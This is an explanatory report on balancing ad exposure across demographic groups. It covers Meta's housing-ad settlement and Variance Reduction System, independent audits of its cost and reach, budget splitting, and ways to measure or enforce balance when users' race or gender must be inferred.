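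The platform's revenue is higher because, in this model, a contest between evenly matched advertisers brings in more money. If the employer's value is *e* and the retailer's is *v*, revenue per impression is *ev*/(*e* + *v*), which rises more and more slowly as *v* grows. Two contests at the retailer's average value of 10 cents therefore earn more than one at 16 and one at 4. The proofs show that equal exposure never earns the platform less than no restriction, whatever the values. Equal exposure can earn less than equal treatment, but only if the employer's value is very low (under 2.9 cents in this example).

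This result differs from that of the auction at the start of the section, where balance cost the platform 2.8%, because that auction already maximized revenue and any limit could only reduce it. The contest in the *Marketing Science* model does not maximize revenue, which leaves room for a rule to strengthen competition. A real platform could be in either position, depending on how well it has tuned its auction.

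In the model's example, both advertisers lose more than a fifth of their profit, men see fewer job ads, and the total number of job ads falls by 9%. The proofs show that the total falls whenever the retailer values the two groups differently. These results contradict the subheading "Everyone Benefits" in the announcement by INFORMS, the journal's publisher, *New Research Finds That an ‘Equal Treatment’ Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2026). Turner (2026) is more careful in *Digital platforms benefit from enacting fair-advertising policies, says Harbert researcher*, writing that advertisers may pay more and that the effect on users depends on whether the aim is to reach more people overall or more of a particular group.

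The result may also depend on there being only one retailer. With two, each could still win women from the other by spending more on them, even if the platform held the job ad's share fixed. The top-up would then cost real money. The model uses no data, which makes it possible to study policies that no platform has tried, but nobody has yet checked the predicted increase in revenue.

### Ways to divide the cost

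Each remedy for leveling down shifts the cost elsewhere. In the last row of the simulation table, where women's alternative is worth 0.40, equal exposure alone costs the platform 1.3%, and nobody sees job ads. Requiring the same total number of impressions costs the platform 3.0% and gives each group 4.5%.

A lower bound for each group does better in some ways than a cap on the difference between groups. If at least 4.5% of each group must see the ad, 4.5% of women see it and men stay at 9.0%. By the same formulas, the platform loses 2.8%, slightly less than under the equal split, and no user group loses job ads. But men still see the ad twice as often as women. Raising women to men's original 9.0% would close the gap without taking anything from men, though the platform would lose 6.4%.

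A lower bound is hard to apply to single ads, because a platform with a hundred employers can't show each of their ads to 4.5% of users in one slot. It suits a group of content, such as all job ads. Peysakhovich and colleagues studied a floor of this kind, which sets a minimum for one user group's combined exposure to a set of advertisers. The platform can implement it with one fixed subsidy for all those advertisers. In the random markets, the floor mostly shifted gains from other advertisers to the subsidized ones, while parity rules could help or hurt either side. A few subsidized advertisers still lost, because rivals pushed out of the subsidized impressions bid up the price of other impressions the subsidized advertisers wanted.

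A requirement on total impressions can apply to a single ad, but someone has to estimate how many impressions the ad would have received without the rule. The simulation calculates this number exactly, while a regulator would have to rely on the platform's estimate or compare the ad with similar ones.

Who pays also depends on the advertiser's budget. Suppose men's impressions cost 1 cent and women's cost 3 cents. An employer with $30 can buy 3,000 impressions to men, or 750 to each group. Keeping the total at 3,000 with an even split would cost $60. The platform could cover the other $30, but it has little reason to do so voluntarily unless balance raises its revenue, as in the *Marketing Science* model. Without that subsidy, the employer has to double its budget or users see half as many job ads.

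Baumann and colleagues recommend that audits check how a platform achieves equality and whether it passes the cost on to users. This requires each group's exposure with and without the rule, because the difference in exposure between groups is zero whether 9% of each group sees a job ad or nobody does. To see whether advertisers are paying instead, an auditor would also need the price per person reached.

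## What happened when a large platform was required to balance its ads?

In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over discrimination in housing ads, and filed a settlement the same day. Meta agreed to change its ad delivery so that the people who see each housing ad are closer in gender and racial makeup to the people eligible to see it. The case offers the best evidence so far of how a balance requirement works in practice.

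### The settlement

The dispute began in August 2018 with a complaint at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the Fair Housing Act. It concerned both the options Meta gave advertisers for choosing an audience and the algorithms that decided who in it saw the ad. The Justice Department called the resulting lawsuit its first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the act.

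Meta denied wrongdoing, and the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) contains no finding that it broke the law. The case therefore did not decide whether the act requires balanced ad delivery. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time. For housing ads, it also had to stop using Special Ad Audiences, the tool that ignored gender but still reproduced most of the skew in an advertiser's list.

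The settlement's main requirement was to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which brings the makeup of the audience that sees certain ads closer to that of the eligible audience. The two sides signed before they had agreed on how well VRS had to work, and the settlement would have expired after about six months if they had never agreed. They set the targets in January 2023, which extended the term to June 27, 2026.

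The settlement covers only housing ads, including ads for mortgages and homeowner's insurance. Later in 2023, Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads in the United States, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023).

### What Meta had to measure

An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. A user group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that this audience received in those 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the ad's own impressions. Meta defines variance, which here is unrelated to variance in statistics, as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios over all user groups.

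Suppose a housing ad targets everyone in a city, and women account for 60% of the ad impressions there. The ad gets 1,000 impressions, 700 of them to women. Its variance by gender is

½ × (|0.60 − 0.70| + |0.40 − 0.30|) = 0.10, or 10%.

So 100 of the 1,000 impressions would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. Because the baseline counts impressions rather than people, it accounts for women spending more time on Facebook.

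In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's paper on VRS, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) defend this baseline by arguing that the ranking algorithms do not influence it. They say that zero variance amounts to equality of opportunity if the advertiser's targeting determines who qualifies for the ad, and to statistical parity if it does not. The second reading seems more accurate for housing, since an ad aimed at a whole city doesn't single out the people who want to move.

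The targets apply to coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The results in the last column come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
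|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A variance of 10% still allows a good deal of skew. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, an ad can go 60% to men and 40% to women, so women see it at two-thirds of men's rate. That would fail a four-fifths rule, while a 5% variance (55% to 45%) would pass. Small groups are even less protected. If Black users account for 10% of the eligible impressions, an ad that never reaches any of them can have a variance of only 10%.

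Meta also measures gender and race separately. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women each account for a quarter of the eligible impressions. An ad that is shown half to Black men and half to white women has zero variance on both measures, even though no Black women or white men see it.

### How VRS changes bids

In Meta's auction, each ad's score is the value of the impression to the advertiser plus an amount for quality. VRS multiplies the advertiser's part:

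score = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality.

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 6 cents and a quality of 1 cent, for a score of 7. It loses to a rival ad that scores 8. If too few women have seen the housing ad and the viewer is probably a woman, VRS might multiply its bid by 1.5, which raises its score to 10.

Who pays for this depends on how the platform sets the price. With the same multiplier, the advertiser could have won with a bid as low as 4.7 cents, since 4.7 × 1.5 + 1 is about 8. If the platform charged that amount, it would follow the same principle as the auction of Celis and colleagues, in which the winner never pays more than the impression is worth to it. If the platform instead treats the raised bid as the advertiser's own, the advertiser pays 7 cents for an impression worth 6. Meta does not tell advertisers what multipliers it applied or how they affected costs.

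VRS uses one model for gender and another for estimated race. For each housing ad in an auction, each model receives the direction of the ad's current imbalance and a numerical summary of the user's behavior, which contains no field for gender or race. Its output counts for or against raising the bid. Meta trained the models on batches of impressions labeled only with the total number in each group, with random noise added to protect privacy. With many such totals, a model can learn which kinds of users tend to correct an imbalance when they are shown the ad.

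VRS adjusts bids by fixed multipliers. Based on past auctions, the upward multiplier is large enough to put a housing ad at the top of the auction about 40% of the time. One version of VRS leaves bids that the models do not raise unchanged, while another lowers them with a multiplier that puts the ad at the bottom about 85% of the time.

The two models can give opposite results, as for a Black woman when an ad has reached too few women but too many Black users. Timmaraju and colleagues treat a tie as a decision not to raise the bid, so in the version that also lowers bids, a tie would seem to reduce the ad's chance of being shown. If the models' results were independent and each supported an increase half the time, VRS would raise a quarter of bids and lower the rest. The actual proportions are unknown, but this design could easily reduce an ad's reach.

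### Meta's results and the outside reviewer

Meta tested both versions of VRS on live ads for two weeks. When VRS could only raise bids, the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% fell by 54% for gender and 30% for race. When it could also lower them, the share fell by 76% and 54%. The effect grew quickly in the first few days and took about two weeks to level off. In simulations, the version that could also lower bids had reduced the share by 92% and 68%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap between the simulated and live results to the demands of running VRS on live traffic and to the simulator's simplified auctions.

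These are relative reductions, so they do not show how many ads were out of balance to begin with. The 2024 compliance figures allow a rough estimate. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, 6.3% exceeded the 10% threshold for gender and 16.2% exceeded it for race. If VRS still had the same relative effect as in the test, the shares without it would have been about 27% and 35%, so most housing ads would have met the threshold without any intervention.

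When the settlement was announced, civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had "never been a question of feasibility." VRS reduced skew substantially, but in 2024 about one in seven of the larger housing ads still exceeded the 10% threshold for race.

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Guidehouse received a table with one row per housing ad, showing the eligible and actual impressions for each group. It recalculated variance and coverage from these numbers, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse could not check the counts against records of individual impressions.

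To test the steps that produce the counts, Guidehouse simulated 10 million users and 10,000 ads and ran them through Meta's process for sampling audiences and estimating race. It found that the sampling was consistent with random selection and that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta must be before assigning a user to a racial group, though it considered Meta's threshold reasonable. It then counted every real ad with doubtful data as a failure. Coverage fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, and Meta still met every target.

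The settlement allowed the reviewer, Guidehouse, to request any information it needed to verify the targets. If Meta refused and talks failed, Meta and the government had to take the dispute to court. But the targets concern only variance. Guidehouse received no data on what advertisers paid and ran no ads of its own.

### An independent test

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested VRS from outside Meta by running the same ads with and without it. An advertiser turns VRS on by labeling an ad as housing. Because Meta can reject a real housing ad that lacks the label, the researchers used non-housing ads and labeled one copy of each as housing. They used six ads: one for a hair product likely to appeal to Black women, a golf ad likely to appeal to white men, two for universities, one for an insurance product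 and one for a financial product.

Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The two copies in each pair used different lists so they would not compete for the same people. Each of the six ads had three repetitions for race and three for gender, which made 36 pairs.

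For race, variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender needed less correction, since variance was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without VRS.

Across the 36 pairs, the copy with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. The two figures are consistent, because reaching 9.8% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. An employer or landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach fewer people, while Meta would collect about the same amount.

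Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the hair ad, which went mostly to Black users and women without VRS. In four of its six pairs, both groups saw less of the ad with VRS. In a fifth pair, one group lost a substantial part of its exposure and the other did not gain a corresponding amount. These counts come from a corrected version of the paper, because the original miscalculated reach and cost for men.

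Baumann and colleagues had predicted this leveling down from simulations. The simulated platform leveled down to save money, but there is no evidence that Meta chose this outcome. Meta's result could also come from a system that lowers bids more often than it raises them.

### How far the test can be trusted

The researchers did not know Meta's eligible ratio for their audiences, so they estimated it as the average delivery ratio of all ads that ran with VRS, which was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. This is partly circular, because ads with VRS will tend to be close to their own average even if VRS steers them all toward the wrong mix.

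However, a separate check supports the estimate. The researchers uploaded equal numbers from each group, but Meta could not match every voter to an account. By Meta's approximate figures, the matched audiences were 43% Black and 57% white, and 45% men and 55% women. These figures count people instead of impressions, but they are close enough to make a large error in the baseline unlikely. The results for reach and cost do not depend on the baseline.

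The average cost increase is harder to generalize. A typical housing campaign could target a whole city rather than a list of 30,000 voters, and with more people to choose from, VRS might reach members of an underserved group at lower prices. Each campaign also ran for only 24 hours, and Imana and colleagues observed that VRS took a few hours to have an effect. A longer campaign could therefore show a larger effect on balance, and perhaps on cost.

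None of the six ads offered a home, and four offered education, insurance or financial products. People who click on golf ads may differ more by race than people who click on apartment listings, so VRS may have had to make larger corrections here than it usually does. The housing label may also change other parts of ad delivery, so VRS may not account for the whole difference in cost.

Meta could answer most of these questions with its own data. Its published test results presumably cover thousands of times more traffic than a researcher could buy, but they include only variance, not reach or price.

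### Job and credit ads

Imana and colleagues tested the voluntary extension by running the hair ad again, three times labeled as a job ad and three times as a credit ad.

| Label | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Ads with job and credit labels had a variance of about 13–18%, compared with an estimated baseline of 42%. This was still well above the 10% threshold for most housing ads. The label seems to have improved delivery only slightly.

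Meta has said it uses the same system for all three kinds of ads, but it has no legal targets for job and credit ads and has not published any of its own. It may tolerate more variance in those ads or apply VRS to fewer of them. Evidence from a single ad cannot show what happens to job ads in general, but it is a reason not to assume that a voluntary measure works as well as the mandatory one with the same name.

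### Three gaps in the terms

The first gap is that the settlement measures impressions rather than people. If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each account for 100 impressions. The variance is then zero if the baseline is also an even split, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by reach instead. They found that Meta could repeat ads in this way and still meet its targets, but they did not find that it does.

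Measuring the number of people reached, rather than impressions, would require a separate baseline. Some groups spend more time on Facebook than others, so equal reach may require a platform to show an ad in a larger share of the page views of people who visit rarely. That could cost more than balancing impressions, though a landlord probably gains more from reaching a new viewer than from showing the same person an ad for the tenth time.

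The second gap is that coverage gives every ad the same weight, so an ad with 1,001 impressions counts as much as one with a million. A target of 81% lets Meta leave 19% of ads out of balance, and Meta may choose which ones. The researchers estimated how much this could matter using a sample of about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. A random 19% of the ads would account for 19% of impressions, while the largest 19% would account for 78.9%.

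Under the weaker target for a 5% variance by race, Meta could exempt the largest 39% of ads, which account for 90.3% of impressions. These percentages are only illustrative, because impressions may be less concentrated among housing ads than among political ones.

The compliance reports are somewhat reassuring. In mid-2024, coverage for race was 85.5% among ads with more than 1,000 impressions and 83.8% among all ads with at least 300, so the smallest ads did worse. But the group with more than 1,000 impressions ranges from a neighborhood landlord's ad to a national campaign. Guidehouse had the impression counts for each ad and could have checked whether the ads that missed the threshold were unusually large. Imana and colleagues recommend this check, along with separate targets for small and large advertisers.

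The third gap is that the targets set no minimum exposure. Meta can reduce variance by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it most, without showing it more often to the other group. The settlement also doesn't require total impressions to stay constant, which was a safeguard in the earlier simulations.

The limits also cover fewer traits than the original complaint. The Justice Department's page on the case lists alleged discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but VRS balances only gender and estimated race. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that VRS also does not address discrimination against people based on a combination of traits, such as discrimination against Black women.

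### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then compared VRS with a much simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A single VRS campaign had the full $20 and could reach all four groups. They again ran 36 comparisons with the same six ads.

In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group and cost less per person. The researchers conclude that the extra cost of VRS comes from Meta's design and is not inherent to balancing ads. They do not present budget splitting as a finished solution, and they credit an earlier study by Lodewijk Gelauff and colleagues with a more sophisticated version.

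The main weakness of the method is that equal spending does not guarantee equal exposure. In the earlier example, an impression cost 1 cent for men and 3 cents for women. An employer that splits $30 evenly would get 1,500 impressions to men and only 500 to women. The skew would match the price difference, even though competition for women's attention is one of the causes of skew that such a rule is supposed to correct. The platform could even out the impressions by spending three-quarters of the budget on ads to women, but it would have to keep adjusting the split as prices changed.

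Reach is also only part of what the advertiser wants. All the campaigns were set to maximize website visits, not the number of people reached. Splitting the budget among four separate groups may reach more people simply because it interferes with Meta's search for those most likely to click. The comparison covered reach and cost per person, so it does not show whether the split campaigns also brought more visits.

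Advertisers generally could not split a housing campaign themselves, because Meta does not let them target such ads by gender, and they rarely know the race of their audience. Meta would have to split it for them, using the same kind of estimates as VRS. It already offers tools that move an advertiser's budget between campaigns automatically. But with two genders and the four racial categories in the settlement, each ad would need eight budgets, and a $20 campaign would have $2.50 for each. In a small town, where some groups might have only a few users, most of the money for those groups might go unspent.

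Even so, the result suggests that ads can be balanced without the higher cost seen under VRS. Budget splitting is also easier to check, because an advertiser can see how much money went to each group but can't see the multipliers in VRS.

### The position in December 2026

The settlement's four-year term and the court's power to enforce it ended on June 27, 2026. The agreement no longer requires Meta to run VRS, meet the coverage targets or pay a reviewer. It is unclear whether VRS still runs and, if so, for which ads. Meta's use of VRS for job and credit ads was always voluntary, so the end of the term did not change its obligations for those ads.

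The public record of compliance is also incomplete. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, and the last covers May to August 2024. Five more reporting periods should have ended before the settlement did.

The agreement barred the government from suing Meta over the same allegations, but only during the agreement's term. It also released Meta from claims that existed in June 2022, but not from claims over Meta's later conduct. The government could therefore bring a new case, but its priorities have changed.

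Many complaints about ad delivery rely on disparate impact, the legal principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A company can usually defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need and that no less harmful practice could meet that need. The principle suits algorithms that learn skew from data, because nobody has to prove that an engineer intended the skew. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the principle applies under the Fair Housing Act.

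In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In September 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, which sued Facebook in 2018, reported that the administration was moving to eliminate a 50-year-old civil rights standard, evidently this one. The group was responding to guidance from 14 state attorneys general, who said that federal and state civil rights protections remained enforceable and that they would keep enforcing them (NFHA, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal the Fair Housing Act, so private groups can still sue under it.

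A case could also proceed without relying on disparate impact if a platform uses a protected trait directly. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on users' sex and race to predict which ads were relevant to them. This allegation is closer to ordinary unequal treatment, although proving it would require access to the algorithm's inputs.

Some challenges concern ads that the settlement never covered. Ebadolahi's organization, Upturn, represents Real Women in Trucking, which asked the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to investigate gender and age discrimination in Facebook's delivery of job ads. VRS would not address the complaint about age even if it worked perfectly. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, DC, sued Meta over the kind of skew in the delivery of for-profit college ads that the 2024 audit of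 education ads had found.

Two European equality bodies found against Meta in 2025. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded in February that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by gender. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October, calling the practice indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Both cases drew on test ads run by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found that ads for some jobs went overwhelmingly to one gender. Neither decision is legally binding, but both bodies treated the platform, not just the employer, as responsible for who sees a job ad.

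## Can exposure be balanced without knowing who belongs to which group?

Meta had to balance housing ads by race, but it estimates its users' race instead of asking for it. Any limit on differences between user groups requires counting how often each group saw the content, which is difficult without knowing who belongs to each group. A platform can use imperfect counts, but errors in them usually make a skew look smaller than it is.

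### Where group labels come from

Many platforms choose not to ask for demographic information at sign-up, partly because of concerns about privacy and misuse, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). In some settings the law forbids collecting it. Meta, however, uses self-reported gender for VRS, and both Meta and LinkedIn have invited users to volunteer demographic information to support fairness work. Self-reports are probably the most accurate source, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

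A platform can also infer traits from behavior or profile details. Google labels users male, female or unknown, based on their settings or a guess from their browsing. LinkedIn infers gender from first names and age from graduation dates. Advertisers can buy labels from data brokers, but *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites research in which brokers' labels were less accurate than a coin flip.

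A balancing system doesn't need a label for each person when it chooses an ad. VRS works from group totals, and Meta adds enough random noise to them that nobody can tell from a total whether any one person is in it, a technique called differential privacy. If the noise changes a count by 15 impressions, a group's share moves by 5 percentage points for an ad with 300 impressions, but by only 0.05 points for an ad with 30,000. Measurements are therefore least reliable for the ads with the fewest impressions and for the smallest groups.

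Noise also makes audits harder. In their evaluation of VRS, Imana and colleagues note that Meta has not disclosed, even to the outside reviewer, how much noise it adds, so Meta could attribute any discrepancy an auditor found to the noise. They also question what the noise protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate of that person's race.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

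That estimate comes from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods. Lending regulators and health researchers have used it too. For each racial group, the method multiplies two numbers,

P(group, given surname) × P(lives in this place, given group),

and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

As an invented example, suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a certain zip code is home to 3 of every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate of living in the zip code gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black people and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white people. A person with that surname in that zip code is therefore Black with probability 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated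 to where people live.

Meta assigns a person to a group when the probability passes 50%, so it would count everyone with this surname and zip code as Black, although a third of them are white. When Imana and colleagues applied the same threshold to 100,000 North Carolina voters, whose race is on public record, 47% of the people labeled Black were white, and another 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labeled white, 14% were Black. With a 70% threshold, 38% of the people labeled Black were white, but a higher threshold leaves out everyone whose name and address are ambiguous.

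### What wrong labels hide

Suppose a site has equal numbers of men and women, and its gender labels are right 80% of the time for both. It shows a job ad to 50% of men and 40% of women. Of the people labeled male, 80% are men and 20% are women, so the site's records show an exposure rate of

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%.

For the people labeled female, the rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%. The true gap is 10 percentage points, but the site measures 6.

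The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates, here 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. This site could therefore pass a rule that allows a measured gap of 6 points with a true gap of 10, and a rule that allows 10 points with a true gap of almost 17. If the labels were no better than a coin flip, the measured gap would be zero whatever the site did. At the error rates from North Carolina, a true 10-point gap between Black and white users would be measured as about 3.5 points.

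The errors matter less when the target is exact equality. In this example, the measured gap is zero only if the true gap is zero, so a system that kept adjusting until the labeled groups were equal would also balance the real groups. This may help explain why VRS balanced the ads in the independent test, which used race from voter records, despite the errors in Meta's estimates.

All this assumes that the skew follows people's true traits. If it instead follows the information used to infer the labels, the measured gap will be larger than the true one. Suppose a system shows an ad to 50% of people in one neighborhood and 40% in another, regardless of race, and an auditor infers race from the neighborhood. The auditor will measure a racial gap of 10 points, but if the neighborhood predicts race correctly 80% of the time, the true gap is 6 points.

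Imana and colleagues think the first case is closer to how Meta works, because its ad system uses detailed behavioral data that probably tracks actual race better than a surname does. Under that assumption, they prove that an audit with inferred traits does not, on average, create a skew where none exists, and it always understates a real one. The proof covers only audits that use paired ads.

A simulation tested what such an audit would miss by comparing an ad skewed against Black users with a neutral one. Each ad went to about 650 people out of an audience of 10,000. When the Black share of recipients was about 4 to 13 percentage points lower for the skewed ad, an auditor with true labels would detect the difference but one with inferred labels would not. Many of the skews that real audits have found are this size. A larger audience narrows the range of missed skews but costs more.

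They correct the audit by working backward from known error rates. In the job-ad example, an auditor who sees rates of 48% and 42% and knows that the labels are right 80% of the time can solve two equations for the true rates, 50% and 40%. The full method does the same with the total counts a platform reports, so it needs no data on individuals. It detected the skews the uncorrected audit had missed.

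The corrected result is less certain than it looks. Dividing a measured gap by 0.6 also enlarges its random error, but the proposed significance test treats the corrected counts as if they were observed directly. With labels that are right 80% of the time, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would have a rate above 10%. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method corrects for the expected error but not its variability. The correction seems useful for estimating the size of a skew, but an auditor who wants to prove that one exists still needs a larger sample.

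### Meeting limits when labels are uncertain

A selection system can use the probabilities of group membership directly instead of turning them into labels. In *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Celis (2020) study this for a system that picks a set of items, such as job candidates to show to a recruiter. In that example, the uncertain trait belongs to the candidates rather than the recruiter.

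One of their simulations shows how a limit can backfire. The system picks 100 of 500 candidates, 40% of whom belong to a minority group, and has to choose equal numbers from the two groups. Of the candidates labeled as minority, 40% belong to the majority, while only 10% of those labeled as majority belong to the minority. If the system picks 50 with each label, it gets about 35 minority candidates, 30 labeled correctly and 5 labeled as majority. Without the limit, it would have picked about 40, because the two groups were equally good. The limit widened the gap between the groups from about 19 points to more than 30.

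The alternative counts a candidate who has a 60% chance of belonging to the minority as 0.6 of a minority candidate, and applies the limits to these expected totals. This reduced the gap to less than 8 points. In a second test, the system estimated race from census surnames and tried to pick equally from four racial groups, using income as the measure of a candidate's value. Without limits, the largest group's share was 72 points above the smallest. Assigning each person the most likely label reduced that gap to 21 points, and using probabilities reduced it to 11. The methods lost up to a third of the total value in this test because some groups had to supply about four times as many candidates as before.

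Mehrotra and Celis also prove a guarantee. If the system selects *n* items from *p* groups, it can choose a margin δ such that, with probability at least

1 − 4*p* × exp(−δ²*n*/3),

the selection is worth at least as much as the best one that meets the limits exactly, and exceeds the limits by at most *p* + 2δ*n* items. The guarantee becomes useful only for large selections. With two groups and 10,000 items, a margin of 0.05 gives a probability of 99.8% and a violation of at most 10 percentage points. With 100 items, the formula gives no assurance at all until δ reaches about 0.25, and by then it permits a violation of more than half the selection. Typical errors are much smaller. If each of 100 candidates has a 60% chance of belonging to a group, the actual number is usually within 10 of the expected 60.

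A ranked list is harder to balance because a limit normally applies to the first few positions as well as the whole list. If every item is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, the first two items come from the same group half the time, and no algorithm can prevent this. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, therefore allow more slack near the top. The number of items from a group in the first *k* positions can exceed the limit by a fraction of order 1/√*k*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this excess is 50% for the first 4 positions, 20% for the first 25 and 10% for the first 100. They prove that no method with the same information can do much better.

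For a list of 25 items, the slack in the theorem is so large that it rules nothing out, and the researchers used far less in their tests. On simulated data, with a balance score on which 1 is best, their method scored 0.81 while keeping at least 98% of the attainable value. Existing methods that treated the labels as correct scored 0.68 or less, below the 0.75 of an unconstrained ranking. The advantage was smaller with real images (0.81, against 0.77 or less) and with the names of chess players (0.67, against about 0.61). The probabilities in both of those tests were badly off. For example, only 31% of the players given a more than 75% chance of being non-white men actually were.

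A platform could count the viewers of an ad in the same way, but Mehrotra and Celis point out that the probabilities have to be right for the people the system actually selects. Suppose 1,000 users each have a 50% chance of being Black, judging by name and address, and the platform shows a golf ad to the 100 of them most likely to click. Adding up the probabilities gives 50 Black viewers. But if browsing history predicts interest in golf, and interest in golf differs by race, the real number could be 20. To correct for this, the platform would need the true race of at least some people who saw the ad, perhaps from a voluntary survey.

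### A campaign with users of unknown gender

Missing labels cause a different problem from wrong labels. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a U.S. state agency that advertised a website offering information, support services and grants to current and prospective small business owners. Women own 39% of U.S. businesses, and the agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally.

The agency's marketing contractor ran two campaigns on Google Search from April to November 2024, each with an average budget of $65 a day. They differed only in the goal set for Google's automated bidding. The first aimed to maximize clicks, and the second aimed to maximize conversions, meaning further clicks on the website's resources. Over 31 weeks, users labeled male received 55.0% of the first campaign's impressions among users with a known gender. The second campaign had no consistent skew. Users labeled male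 were more likely to click and users labeled female slightly more likely to convert, so the choice of goal may have caused the difference, but the researchers could not confirm this from outside Google.

The obvious remedy, splitting the budget into separate campaigns for men and women, excludes everyone labeled unknown on Google. Many of these users are just not logged in, but Corpus and Koenecke cite research suggesting that they are also more likely to have low incomes or to be non-binary, so a public agency has good reason not to exclude them.

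Google doesn't let advertisers target unknown users alone, but it lets them exclude one gender. The researchers used this to build four campaigns for each bidding goal. The campaigns ran in two alternating pairs, which prevented the agency from bidding against itself. One pair separated women from men and unknown users, and the other separated men from women and unknown users. Half the budget went to the campaigns for each gender, and the test ran for six weeks in January and February 2025.

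| Audience of each campaign | Men's share of impressions when maximizing clicks (99% interval) | Men's share when maximizing conversions (99% interval) | Cost per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 55.0% (54.8–55.4%) | 48.6% (48.0–49.1%) | Lowest |
| One gender plus unknown users | 54.7% (53.3–56.1%) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1%) | Middle |
| One gender only | 52.2% (51.0–53.4%) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3%) | Highest |

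Corpus and Koenecke describe the version with unknown users as a useful middle ground between skew and cost. The cost results support this, but the evidence on skew is weaker. In the campaign that maximized clicks, the only one with a consistent skew, men's share of impressions fell by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. At the scale of the original campaign, that change would reach about 400 more women, compared with more than 4,000 when each campaign targeted only one gender.

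Spending became more even than impressions did. Men's share of spending fell from 56.3% to 53.2% with unknown users included, and to 49.9% without them. Even with the budget split equally, men received 52.2% of impressions, because showing an ad to women cost about 10% more per impression. If prices had stayed the same, spending about 52% of the budget on women would have closed the gap. The researchers therefore recommend adjusting the split continuously. The price difference was much smaller in the campaigns that included unknown users.

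The higher cost of splitting is consistent with the earlier finding that split budgets were cheaper than VRS on Meta, because that study compared two ways of balancing an ad, while this one compared splitting against not balancing at all. This comparison is also less controlled, since the original campaigns ran in a different season and for five times as long, and the new ones had to learn from scratch. The figures for targeting only one gender come from half of the four-campaign design because the agency could not afford to test that approach separately.

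Because some users' gender is unknown, the true skew could be larger or smaller than the table shows. The researchers simulated several possibilities, including one in which 58% of unknown users are men, which is a marketing firm's estimate for all Google users. In most of these simulations, the version with unknown users was closer to balance than the original. But if unknown users accounted for a third of impressions and the group was 58% male, a campaign that was perfectly balanced among labeled users would be 52.7% male overall. Meta's compliance figures have a similar gap because they leave out impressions to people of unknown gender.

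### What the law allows

U.S. employers and landlords cannot target their ads by gender or race, so the platform would have to make this kind of adjustment for them. It is uncertain to what extent the platform can legally do this.

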